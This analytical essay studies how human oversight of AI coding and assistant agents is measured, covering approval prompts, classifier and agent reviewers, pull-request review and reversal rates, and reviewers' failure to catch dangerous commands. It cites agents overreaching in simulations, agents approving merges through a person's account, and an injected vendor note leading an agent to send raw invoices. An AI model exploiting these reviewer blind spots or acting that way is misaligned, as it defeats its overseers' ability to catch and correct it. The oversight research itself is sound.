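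Actions that nobody reviews can also do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the user had seen a prompt that gave too little information to judge the action. A refusal rate would exclude the first group and count the second as agreement. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often unreviewed actions cause harm.

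Coverage seems to fall as tasks get harder. Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models, counting each tool use as one action. It found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement is also a broader measure than coverage as defined here, since a person can be involved in a task without reviewing a particular action.

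### When software does the reviewing

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for most terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. In this mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reading and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The user sees a prompt only in special cases, such as when a rule requires one.

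OpenAI has published the clearest figures on how such a change affects coverage. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but needs permission to act outside it. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which uses a second AI agent to review these requests. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 720 of which needed permission. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

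| Of 10,000 Codex actions | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 0 | 720 |
| Went to the user | 720 | 3 |
| Coverage | 7.2% | 0.03% |

If users refused 3 percent of the 720 manual prompts, the same share as Claude Code's users refuse, they would stop about 22 actions. With Auto-review they see only 3 requests, so they can't refuse more than 3. But the refusal rate per prompt might rise sharply, because another reviewer has already denied the few requests that still reach a person. If the user refused one of the three, the rate would be 33 percent of prompts and 0.01 percent of actions. Refusal rates from before and after the switch to Auto-review therefore can't be compared.

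The same problem arises when users switch modes according to the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people work this way, manual prompts will increasingly come from the riskiest sessions, and users may refuse more of them even if the agent hasn't changed.

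The classifier's blocks limit the agent's discretion, but they can't replace the missing human refusals because they don't show what the user thinks. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Its first stage alone, a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, would have stopped 8.5 percent. Leaving out the second stage would have increased the number of blocks about twentyfold, with no change in the agent or in what users wanted.

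Some blocks do carry out a user's wishes. If a user tells Claude not to upload any code until they have reviewed it, the classifier will block any attempt to upload it before then. This is closer to a rule set in advance than to an override, since the user isn't reacting to the particular action. Users can also approve an action that the classifier has blocked, which overrules the classifier in the agent's favor. A log would be very hard to interpret if it didn't record who blocked the action and who allowed it.

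Different units can also make these rates hard to compare. Gusto found a classifier denial in about 10 percent of its sessions, while Auto-review had 7 denials in 10,000 actions. These rates may not be far apart, because a session can include hundreds of actions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. She attributes this to sessions pausing less often, so the figure seems to include stops for permission and can't be compared with the 5 to 9 percent of turns that users choose to interrupt.

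A reviewer can also approve nearly everything and still be careful if nearly everything it sees is harmless, so what a high approval rate means depends on how well the reviewer catches requests it should deny. Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of real requests, slightly more than the 97 percent that Claude Code's users approve. But it denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overreached, whereas people in an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw.

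### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks employees gave it doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff gave Claude more autonomy and got better results while needing to intervene less.

On this reading, congruence rose because Claude more often did what employees wanted, so they had less to correct. The improvement in success supports this, since inattention by employees wouldn't by itself make Claude better at its work, but it isn't conclusive. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average for sessions in general. The number of interventions per session also depends on how long sessions are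 and what people use them for.

Interventions may also have fallen because employees looked at less of the work. They were under growing pressure to do so. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours interactively for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck and describe employees building tools to monitor their agents instead of reading all the output. These figures come from well after the fall in interventions, so they make this explanation plausible but don't show that it was true in 2025.

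Both readings could easily be right. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks less as the delegate improves, so overrides fall with the square of the share of unwanted proposals. Interventions fell by 39 percent. If employees behaved like that principal, and the number of proposals and the difficulty and benefits of checking stayed the same, unwanted proposals would have needed to fall by only 22 percent, and less checking would explain the rest of the decline. To work out how much each contributed to the real decline, Anthropic would need to know how much of Claude's work its employees examined in August and in December, which a count of interventions doesn't include.

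## Edits, refused work and reversals after an AI agent has finished

People can also overrule an AI agent after it has finished, by refusing, editing or undoing its work. Outsiders can study these overrides more easily than refused prompts and plans, because open-source projects publish proposed changes and their outcomes. These records usually show which account accepted a change, but not whether anyone read it.

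### Accepted and refused pull requests

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 7,156 of them from fairly popular projects and found that the projects accepted 69 percent. These pull requests were opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives newer figures from public projects and the share of merged pull requests that had a human reviewer other than the author.

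| Agent | Accepted, AIDev | Accepted, 2026 | Merged work with a human reviewer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.9% | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 77.9% | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68.0% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 74.5% | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 61.6% | 61.3% | 41.7% |

The two sets of acceptance rates cover different projects, and the AIDev figure for Claude Code rests on only 139 pull requests, so the changes between them may not mean much. Rates also differ between studies of the same agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts Copilot's at 45 percent, 23 points below the AIDev figure in the table. One possible reason is that studies treat pull requests that are still open differently. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) leaves them out, while counting them as not accepted would lower the rate. But leaving them out can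 inflate the rate if people merge good work within minutes and take weeks to give up on bad work.

A refused pull request doesn't always mean that someone disagreed with the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-coded sample in which most refusals came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failed builds or tests. A duplicate may be good work, and reviewers may never have examined an abandoned pull request.

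Whether agents or human developers have the higher merge rate can depend on which projects are compared. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 87.4 percent of pull requests from agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed, and 78.9 percent of those from humans. But within the same project, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the humans'. The agents had apparently sent more of their work to projects that accept nearly all pull requests.

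A merge rate also depends on who can merge. In five projects from *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, 41 percent of agents' pull requests and 80 percent of humans' were merged. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' pull requests and 53 percent of the humans', and about 95 percent of the approved ones in each group were merged. But 61 percent of the humans' unapproved pull requests were also merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12 percent of the agents'. If the humans' unapproved pull requests had been merged at the agents' rate, the humans' overall merge rate would have been about 57 percent, closing more than half of the gap.

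Almost all the agent pull requests in those five projects came from Devin, which opens them from its own bot account. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of whoever started the agent, and that person can often merge them too. This difference may partly explain Devin's low acceptance rates.

### Merges without a human reviewer

Amplifying found that 44 percent of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. Projects also merge many human pull requests without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project merged 34.5 percent of its agent pull requests and 30.5 percent of its human ones this way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects, found that 58 percent of the reviewed agent pull requests had only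 AI reviewers.

A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked. But merge times suggest that many people didn't look for long. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found that among merged agent pull requests, 80 percent of those with no review or comment were merged within six minutes of being opened, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some developers may have read the code earlier, while the agent was writing it.

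Self-merged work is hard to interpret. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 78 percent of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58 percent of merged human ones. The developer behind the account may have read every line or none of it, or may have let the agent merge its own work. A developer who read the agent's code could reasonably count as an independent reviewer, but the merge is not evidence that they read it.

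Even an approval from a second account may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main version of its code. Manji had Claude Code sessions review colleagues' pull requests and submit approvals through Manji's own GitHub account. All 263 merges that Manji examined from October 3 to 16, 2026 had a valid approval on record, but 71 (27 percent) had only an approval submitted by an agent. Manji had sometimes made the decision and sometimes left it to the agent, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which.

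Logs can also understate human involvement. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that a human had finished reviewing before a bot carried out the merge in 33 of the 54 merges that the logs attributed to an automated approver.

Self-merged work should therefore have its own category and count as unreviewed unless something else shows that a person examined it. If the review shares in the table applied to all merged work, people other than the author would have reviewed and accepted about 30 percent of Claude Code's pull requests and 58 percent of Cursor's, even though Claude Code's acceptance rate is much higher. These figures are rough because the review shares come from a small sample of larger projects.

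### Changing the wording or the decision

Edits are harder to count than refusals, because a person who edits a draft accepts some of it and rejects the rest. Suppose an AI agent drafts an email denying a customer a refund. One employee softens the tone and sends it, while another rewrites it to offer the refund. A yes-or-no count would record one edit for each, though only the second employee overruled the agent's decision.

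*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard record that distinguishes edits that refine how an agent's decision is expressed from edits that substitute a different decision. When someone edits an agent's draft under CHAP, the software saves the original, the exact changes, the result and the person's reasons. The record can also include a field called "intent_preserved", which is "true" for a refining edit and "false" for a substituting one. Shahid and colleagues argue that frequent refining edits point to a problem with how the agent delivers its decisions, while frequent substituting edits point to poor judgment. Both kinds are evidence that someone looked at the draft, but only a substituting edit shows disagreement with the decision.

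The line between the two isn't always clear, and CHAP leaves users to draw it. In one of the paper's examples, an employee makes an email about a damaged order warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The record marks the agent's intent as preserved, although requesting a credit looks like a new decision. Labelling each change separately would deal with mixed edits like this one.

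The usual alternative is to measure how much text changed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly use edit distance, which typically counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Researchers can use software to calculate this from old records, without asking anyone what they meant. But changing "We can refund you" to "We cannot refund you" reverses the meaning by adding only three letters, whereas making a refusal friendlier might change every sentence.

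In code, too, the size of an edit is a poor guide to the importance of the decision behind it. A developer who shortens the life of a password-reset link from 24 hours to 1 makes a security decision by changing two characters, while renaming a variable might change 30 files without involving any important decision. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried a measure that ignores changes to names, values and formatting. It would correctly ignore the renamed variable but also ignore the new time limit.

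In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI model wrote paragraphs expressing them. Participants were told to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and the median edited version had a similarity score of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Most of these edits were probably refinements, but changing a few words can reverse an opinion, so the score alone can't show which edits changed the meaning. A practical compromise would be to calculate edit distance for every output and have people sort a random sample of edits into refinements and substitutions.

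People also edit AI drafts for reasons other than factual errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details in AI-drafted notes, but also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians, who also made changes to reduce legal risk and meet billing rules. An agent that wasn't given those rules could receive many substantial edits even if it described the patient accurately.

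An edit also doesn't show that the person checked the rest of the draft. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. They sometimes fixed one problem and left another in the same description, and most of them missed certain subtle errors. Experts do better with some errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found that one of 50 drafts described a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate a rate, but a log that recorded only whether each physician had edited the note might not show who had left the error in.

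### Giving reversals time to happen

Reversal rates have a further problem, which is that recent work has had less time for anyone to undo it. Suppose an agent's user merges 100 of its changes at the start of January, 100 at the start of February and 100 at the start of March. The team undoes 4 changes from each batch in the first month after merging, 3 in the second and 2 in the third. At the end of March, the records look like this:

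| Batch | Undone in first month | Undone in second month | Undone in third month | Undone so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9% |
| February | 4 | 3 | – | 7% |
| March | 4 | – | – | 4% |

The reversal rate seems to have fallen by more than half, although nothing about the agent or the team has changed.

The simplest solution is a fixed window. If the team counts only reversals within a month of merging, the rate is 4 percent for every batch, but this ignores anything people discover later.

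Survival analysis uses the later months as well. It calculates the share of changes that last through each month, using only those the team could observe for that month, and multiplies the shares together. All 300 changes had a first month, and 288 lasted through it. Of these, 192 also had a second month, and 186 lasted. Only 93 of those had a third month, and 91 lasted. The share that lasts three months is therefore

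(288 ÷ 300) × (186 ÷ 192) × (91 ÷ 93) ≈ 0.91

This gives a reversal rate of 9 percent after three months, the same as January's. The method assumes that newer changes will fare like older ones, so the result would be misleading if the agent had improved a lot in March.

Unequal waiting times have affected published comparisons of agent and human pull requests. AIDev's records stop at the end of July 2025, but Russo collected human pull requests from the same projects in June 2026, so these had up to eleven more months to close. When Russo applied the same cutoff to both groups, 8 percent of the closed human pull requests counted as open instead.

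Studies of merged agent code often use survival analysis, but they usually count more than just reversals. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed code for at least five months and counted it as surviving until someone changed or deleted it. The paper points out that a change doesn't imply a defect, because people also alter code to add features. Code can also survive because nobody uses it.

The results depend on the method. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and ran 88 analyses of how long the lines lasted. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed people modifying its code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. That number fell to 3 when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project often being kept or changed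 together. The second approach is more convincing because deleting a thousand lines in one cleanup is closer to one decision than a thousand.

### Twice the work and a steady share of reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, also increased, but more slowly than pull requests overall, so their share fell slightly.

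The extra work may have been sound. He and colleagues found that in the week after merging AI-authored work, developers opened a bug fix in the same project 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other work. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

Or perhaps nobody had found the faults yet. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Much of the growth in output also came in early 2026, just before the study ended, which left little time for slow-developing problems to appear.

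The revert figure can't settle this, because it is the share of new pull requests that are reverts, not the share of new work that is later reverted. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 5 percent of them, always two months later. It makes 50 reverts a month. If its output doubles to 2,000 changes a month, it will still make 50 reverts a month for the next two months, so reverts will fall from 5 to 2.5 percent of the total, even though the team will eventually revert 5 percent of the new work. He and colleagues acknowledge that growth dilutes the figure. A better measure would match each revert to the change it undid and count only reverts made within a fixed time after that change.

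They conclude that the results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out hidden costs. This seems right, since if a lot of code had broken immediately, the share of reverts should have risen within weeks. AI reviewers may also have caught some faults before the code was merged, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The figures on human review are more informative about discretion. The share of pull requests that no human other than the author reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, while the revert share barely moved. Developers and their agents were therefore settling many more changes on their own.

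### Work that is hard to undo

Some actions can't be reversed, so they don't belong in the denominator of a reversal rate. An agent that only sends emails will have a reversal rate of zero, however many of those emails its user regrets. People may still try to make up for such actions, for example by sending an apology, but a log may record the apology as a new task. CHAP can mark one piece of work as replacing another, which would preserve the connection between the apology and the original email.

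More often, undoing the work is possible but expensive. A sensible user will undo an unwanted change only if leaving it would cost more than undoing it. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 changes are unwanted, and leaving them would cost $100 for the first, $200 for the second, and so on up to $1,000. If each change costs $150 to undo, the user will undo nine. If each costs $850, the user will undo only two. The reversal rate falls from 9 to 2 percent, although the user disagrees with the same 10 changes.

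Undoing something often gets harder with time, because other work comes to depend on it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how people and software can copy, summarize and reuse an error in an AI-drafted medical note after a clinician signs it. Correcting the original note doesn't necessarily correct the copies. Similarly, developers who find a fault in code that many newer features rely on may fix it with a small patch instead of removing the original change. A reversal rate would miss that override, even with a long window, unless it also counted corrective edits.

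People may also take more care before approving work that they can't easily undo. The Gusto engineer who checks each action on live infrastructure by hand will probably refuse more actions beforehand and reverse fewer afterwards. In that case a low reversal rate would reflect tight control, whereas for easily reversed changes it might reflect agreement or neglect. Two agents' reversal rates are therefore comparable only if their work was about equally hard to undo and people checked it about as carefully beforehand.

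## How often human reviewers miss what they should have stopped

People must notice that something is wrong before they can refuse a command, interrupt an agent or undo its work. Their detection rate is the share of unwanted actions shown to them that they stop. Researchers can't calculate this rate from an ordinary log, because they don't know which approved actions the principal would have refused after a proper look. They can measure it in experiments where they choose the unwanted actions themselves.

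### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

For a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment, which included answering permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. In a planted test like this, someone inserts an action known to be bad among real ones to see whether the reviewer stops it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

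Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The detection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5 percent, so they would have added little as a second check.

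Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers stopped acceptable actions, known as their false-rejection rate. This matters because some testers may have refused the dangerous command for reasons unrelated to the danger. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts. If the testers did the same, those who had already answered 50 prompts refused the dangerous command at nearly the same rate as any other.

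Fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but some of it could also come from differences between testers, unless Anthropic chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts in a session, and so make up more of the group that saw the command late.

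The testers also had little reason to check commands carefully. The code wasn't theirs, and wiping a disposable test environment would do them no harm, so approving a command unread could be a sensible way to save effort. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would presumably look harder. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

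Its data from real sessions also show developers letting harmful actions through. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But the figures don't give a detection rate, because they don't show how many harmful actions the developers refused, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each mode.

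The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that people who click through prompts can miss most dangerous commands, but it doesn't reliably predict how many a particular developer would miss.

### What people approve when reviewing is the whole job

Participants in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, only had to supervise, whereas the testers also had coding to do, which the prompts interrupted. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, followed a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

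Yan compared three permission systems. The first group of participants approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest, including all 7 overreaching ones. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed the action, required the assistant to ask first, or prohibited it.

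| | Approved every action themselves | AI model chose what to ask | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Shown to participants | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved, of those shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Carried out, of all overreaching actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The participants who wrote rules seem to have been by far the least careful, but part of the difference comes from which decisions are counted. Someone who would always refuse to let an assistant read private messages can write a "never" rule, which removes their refusals from the prompts. The people who still see the prompt are more open to saying yes, so the approval rate rises even if everyone judges each action exactly as before.

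The rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreaching actions and allowed another 15 without a prompt, so participants never saw 46 of them. If they had seen all 46 and refused every one, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent. That is well above the other groups' rates, so the missing prompts can explain at most about half of the gap between this group and the people who reviewed every action themselves.

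Yan can't say what explains the rest. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they relaxed when the prompts came. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited more than half of the rule writers later and didn't assign them at random. But the 16 assigned at random let through a similar amount of overreach, so this is probably not the main reason.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent asked. For private data, where every action in the simulation was overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". Those 23 then approved about 70 percent of the requests to read their bank transactions or private messages.

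Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, but a traveler may be glad to have an assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 90 percent of the participants who saw that request approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain as agreement. Before the simulation, Yan had asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. The rule writers later saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions of kinds they had said they would never allow, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have just gone along with the assistant. Asking people how much control they have wouldn't show which, because all three groups felt about equally in control.

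### Prompts that leave out the danger

A careful reviewer can also approve something forbidden because the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A few steps later, malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

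Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
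| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, since each type of prompt had only 20 volunteers.

Someone who approves report.csv based on a short description isn't strictly rubber-stamping it, because even a careful reading of the prompt would have revealed no reason to refuse. Better prompts would help this careful reviewer, but they may do little for someone who clicks "approve" by reflex.

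Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share of dangerous commands Anthropic's testers stopped. This is odd, because most of the violations the volunteers saw were subtle, while Anthropic's commands were plainly dangerous. Of the many differences between the studies, how often reviewers saw something unsafe is especially likely to matter. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while each tester saw a single dangerous command in a whole session.

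### Why people miss rare things

People searching pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss it more often when targets are rare. In the first experiment on this effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that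 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread them over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

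The cancers were often visible. Of the 15 that the radiologists missed in their normal work, 7 were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on them. But Evans and colleagues point out that these differences should have made the radiologists less motivated in the laboratory, where they did better.

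The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop looking sooner. This is often sensible, because an ambiguous shape is then more likely to be harmless. It should also produce fewer false alarms. Evans and colleagues' radiologists did raise slightly fewer in the clinic, though the difference could be due to chance.

Another explanation is that people may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). In the experiment, 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls and were regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. They were more likely to miss a T when 10 percent of the displays contained one than when 50 percent did, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.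 This is only one experiment, and it relies on people's own reports of their attention. If the explanation is right, changing reviewers' standards won't help much, because they miss things when they aren't paying attention.

Some of the misses may be slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people who got used to answering "no target" answered faster and faster, but caught many of their own errors when they could correct their last response. An AI agent usually runs a command as soon as the user approves it, so a user who spots the problem a second later has to interrupt the agent or undo the damage. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

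Most other remedies have not worked well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only when they mixed in short bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, and this also produced more false alarms.

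None of these experiments involved permission prompts, and judging a command is different from finding a shape in a picture. But if rarity has a similar effect on people who supervise AI agents, their detection rate will fall as the agents improve. Suppose unwanted actions fall from 10 percent of an agent's proposals to 1 percent, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80 to 60 percent as a result. Ignoring false rejections, the override rate drops from 8 percent to 0.6 percent, which is more than a thirteenfold fall, although unwanted proposals fell only tenfold. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal deliberately checks a better delegate less often, but in this example the override rate exaggerates the agent's improvement even if the reviewer means to check just as carefully.

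Rarity might also explain part of the decline in Anthropic's study. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts is more tired than one who has answered five, but has also learned that dangerous prompts are very rare.

### Habit, trust and too much to read

People also get used to the prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. A permission prompt for a dangerous command looks much like the dozens of harmless ones before it, apart from the command.

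*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses several other causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, and an AI agent almost always presents its proposal first. Workload makes both problems worse, because someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking whether each step is correct and safe and what it might lead to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

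Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Similarly, a developer who lets an agent write all the code may gradually lose the skill and the knowledge of that code needed to judge the agent's work.

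They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, as Cursor does, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly will train them to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next agents will then be harder to check, and their users will presumably look even less closely.

Much of the evidence that reviewers get worse comes from other settings, such as people writing essays with chatbots, or from developers' descriptions of their own boredom. Anthropic's tester study supports the claim that reviewers get worse during a session, but it can't show that they lose skill, because that would require testing the same people repeatedly over months. Long-term skill loss is plausible but largely untested among people who review AI agents.

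Claude Code's users often send plans back, and experienced users interrupt more than beginners, which suggests that people still pay attention when they think it matters. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that oversight simply decays, but it doesn't show that people would catch a serious problem. For example, a developer can send back a plan to ask for a different page layout and miss the step that exposes customers' passwords.

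Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person has to authorize an agent's actions while it works. People have adapted by arranging to see fewer approval prompts, but that doesn't make them better at judging the ones they still see.

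One suggestion is to track whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less over time, as a sign of growing acquiescence. This comparison seems most useful within a single session, because over several months the agent may improve and give the reviewer less to disagree with.

### Officials who were free to disagree

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a scoring system, much simpler than an AI agent, to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that many clerks let the computer decide. Others treated the score as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

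A count of changed profiles would not have distinguished between these clerks very well. Much of the score came from an interview that the clerk conducted at a computer. A clerk could overrule the software before it produced a score by choosing answers to fit a particular profile, and the records would show no change. Changing a profile afterwards was more trouble because, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded the change and the clerk was expected to type a justification. A clerk who mildly disagreed with a profile had good reason to leave it alone, so a low rate of changes would partly reflect the effort of making them.

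Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An officer fills in a form, the software calculates a risk level, and the level affects how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes from the same figure that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

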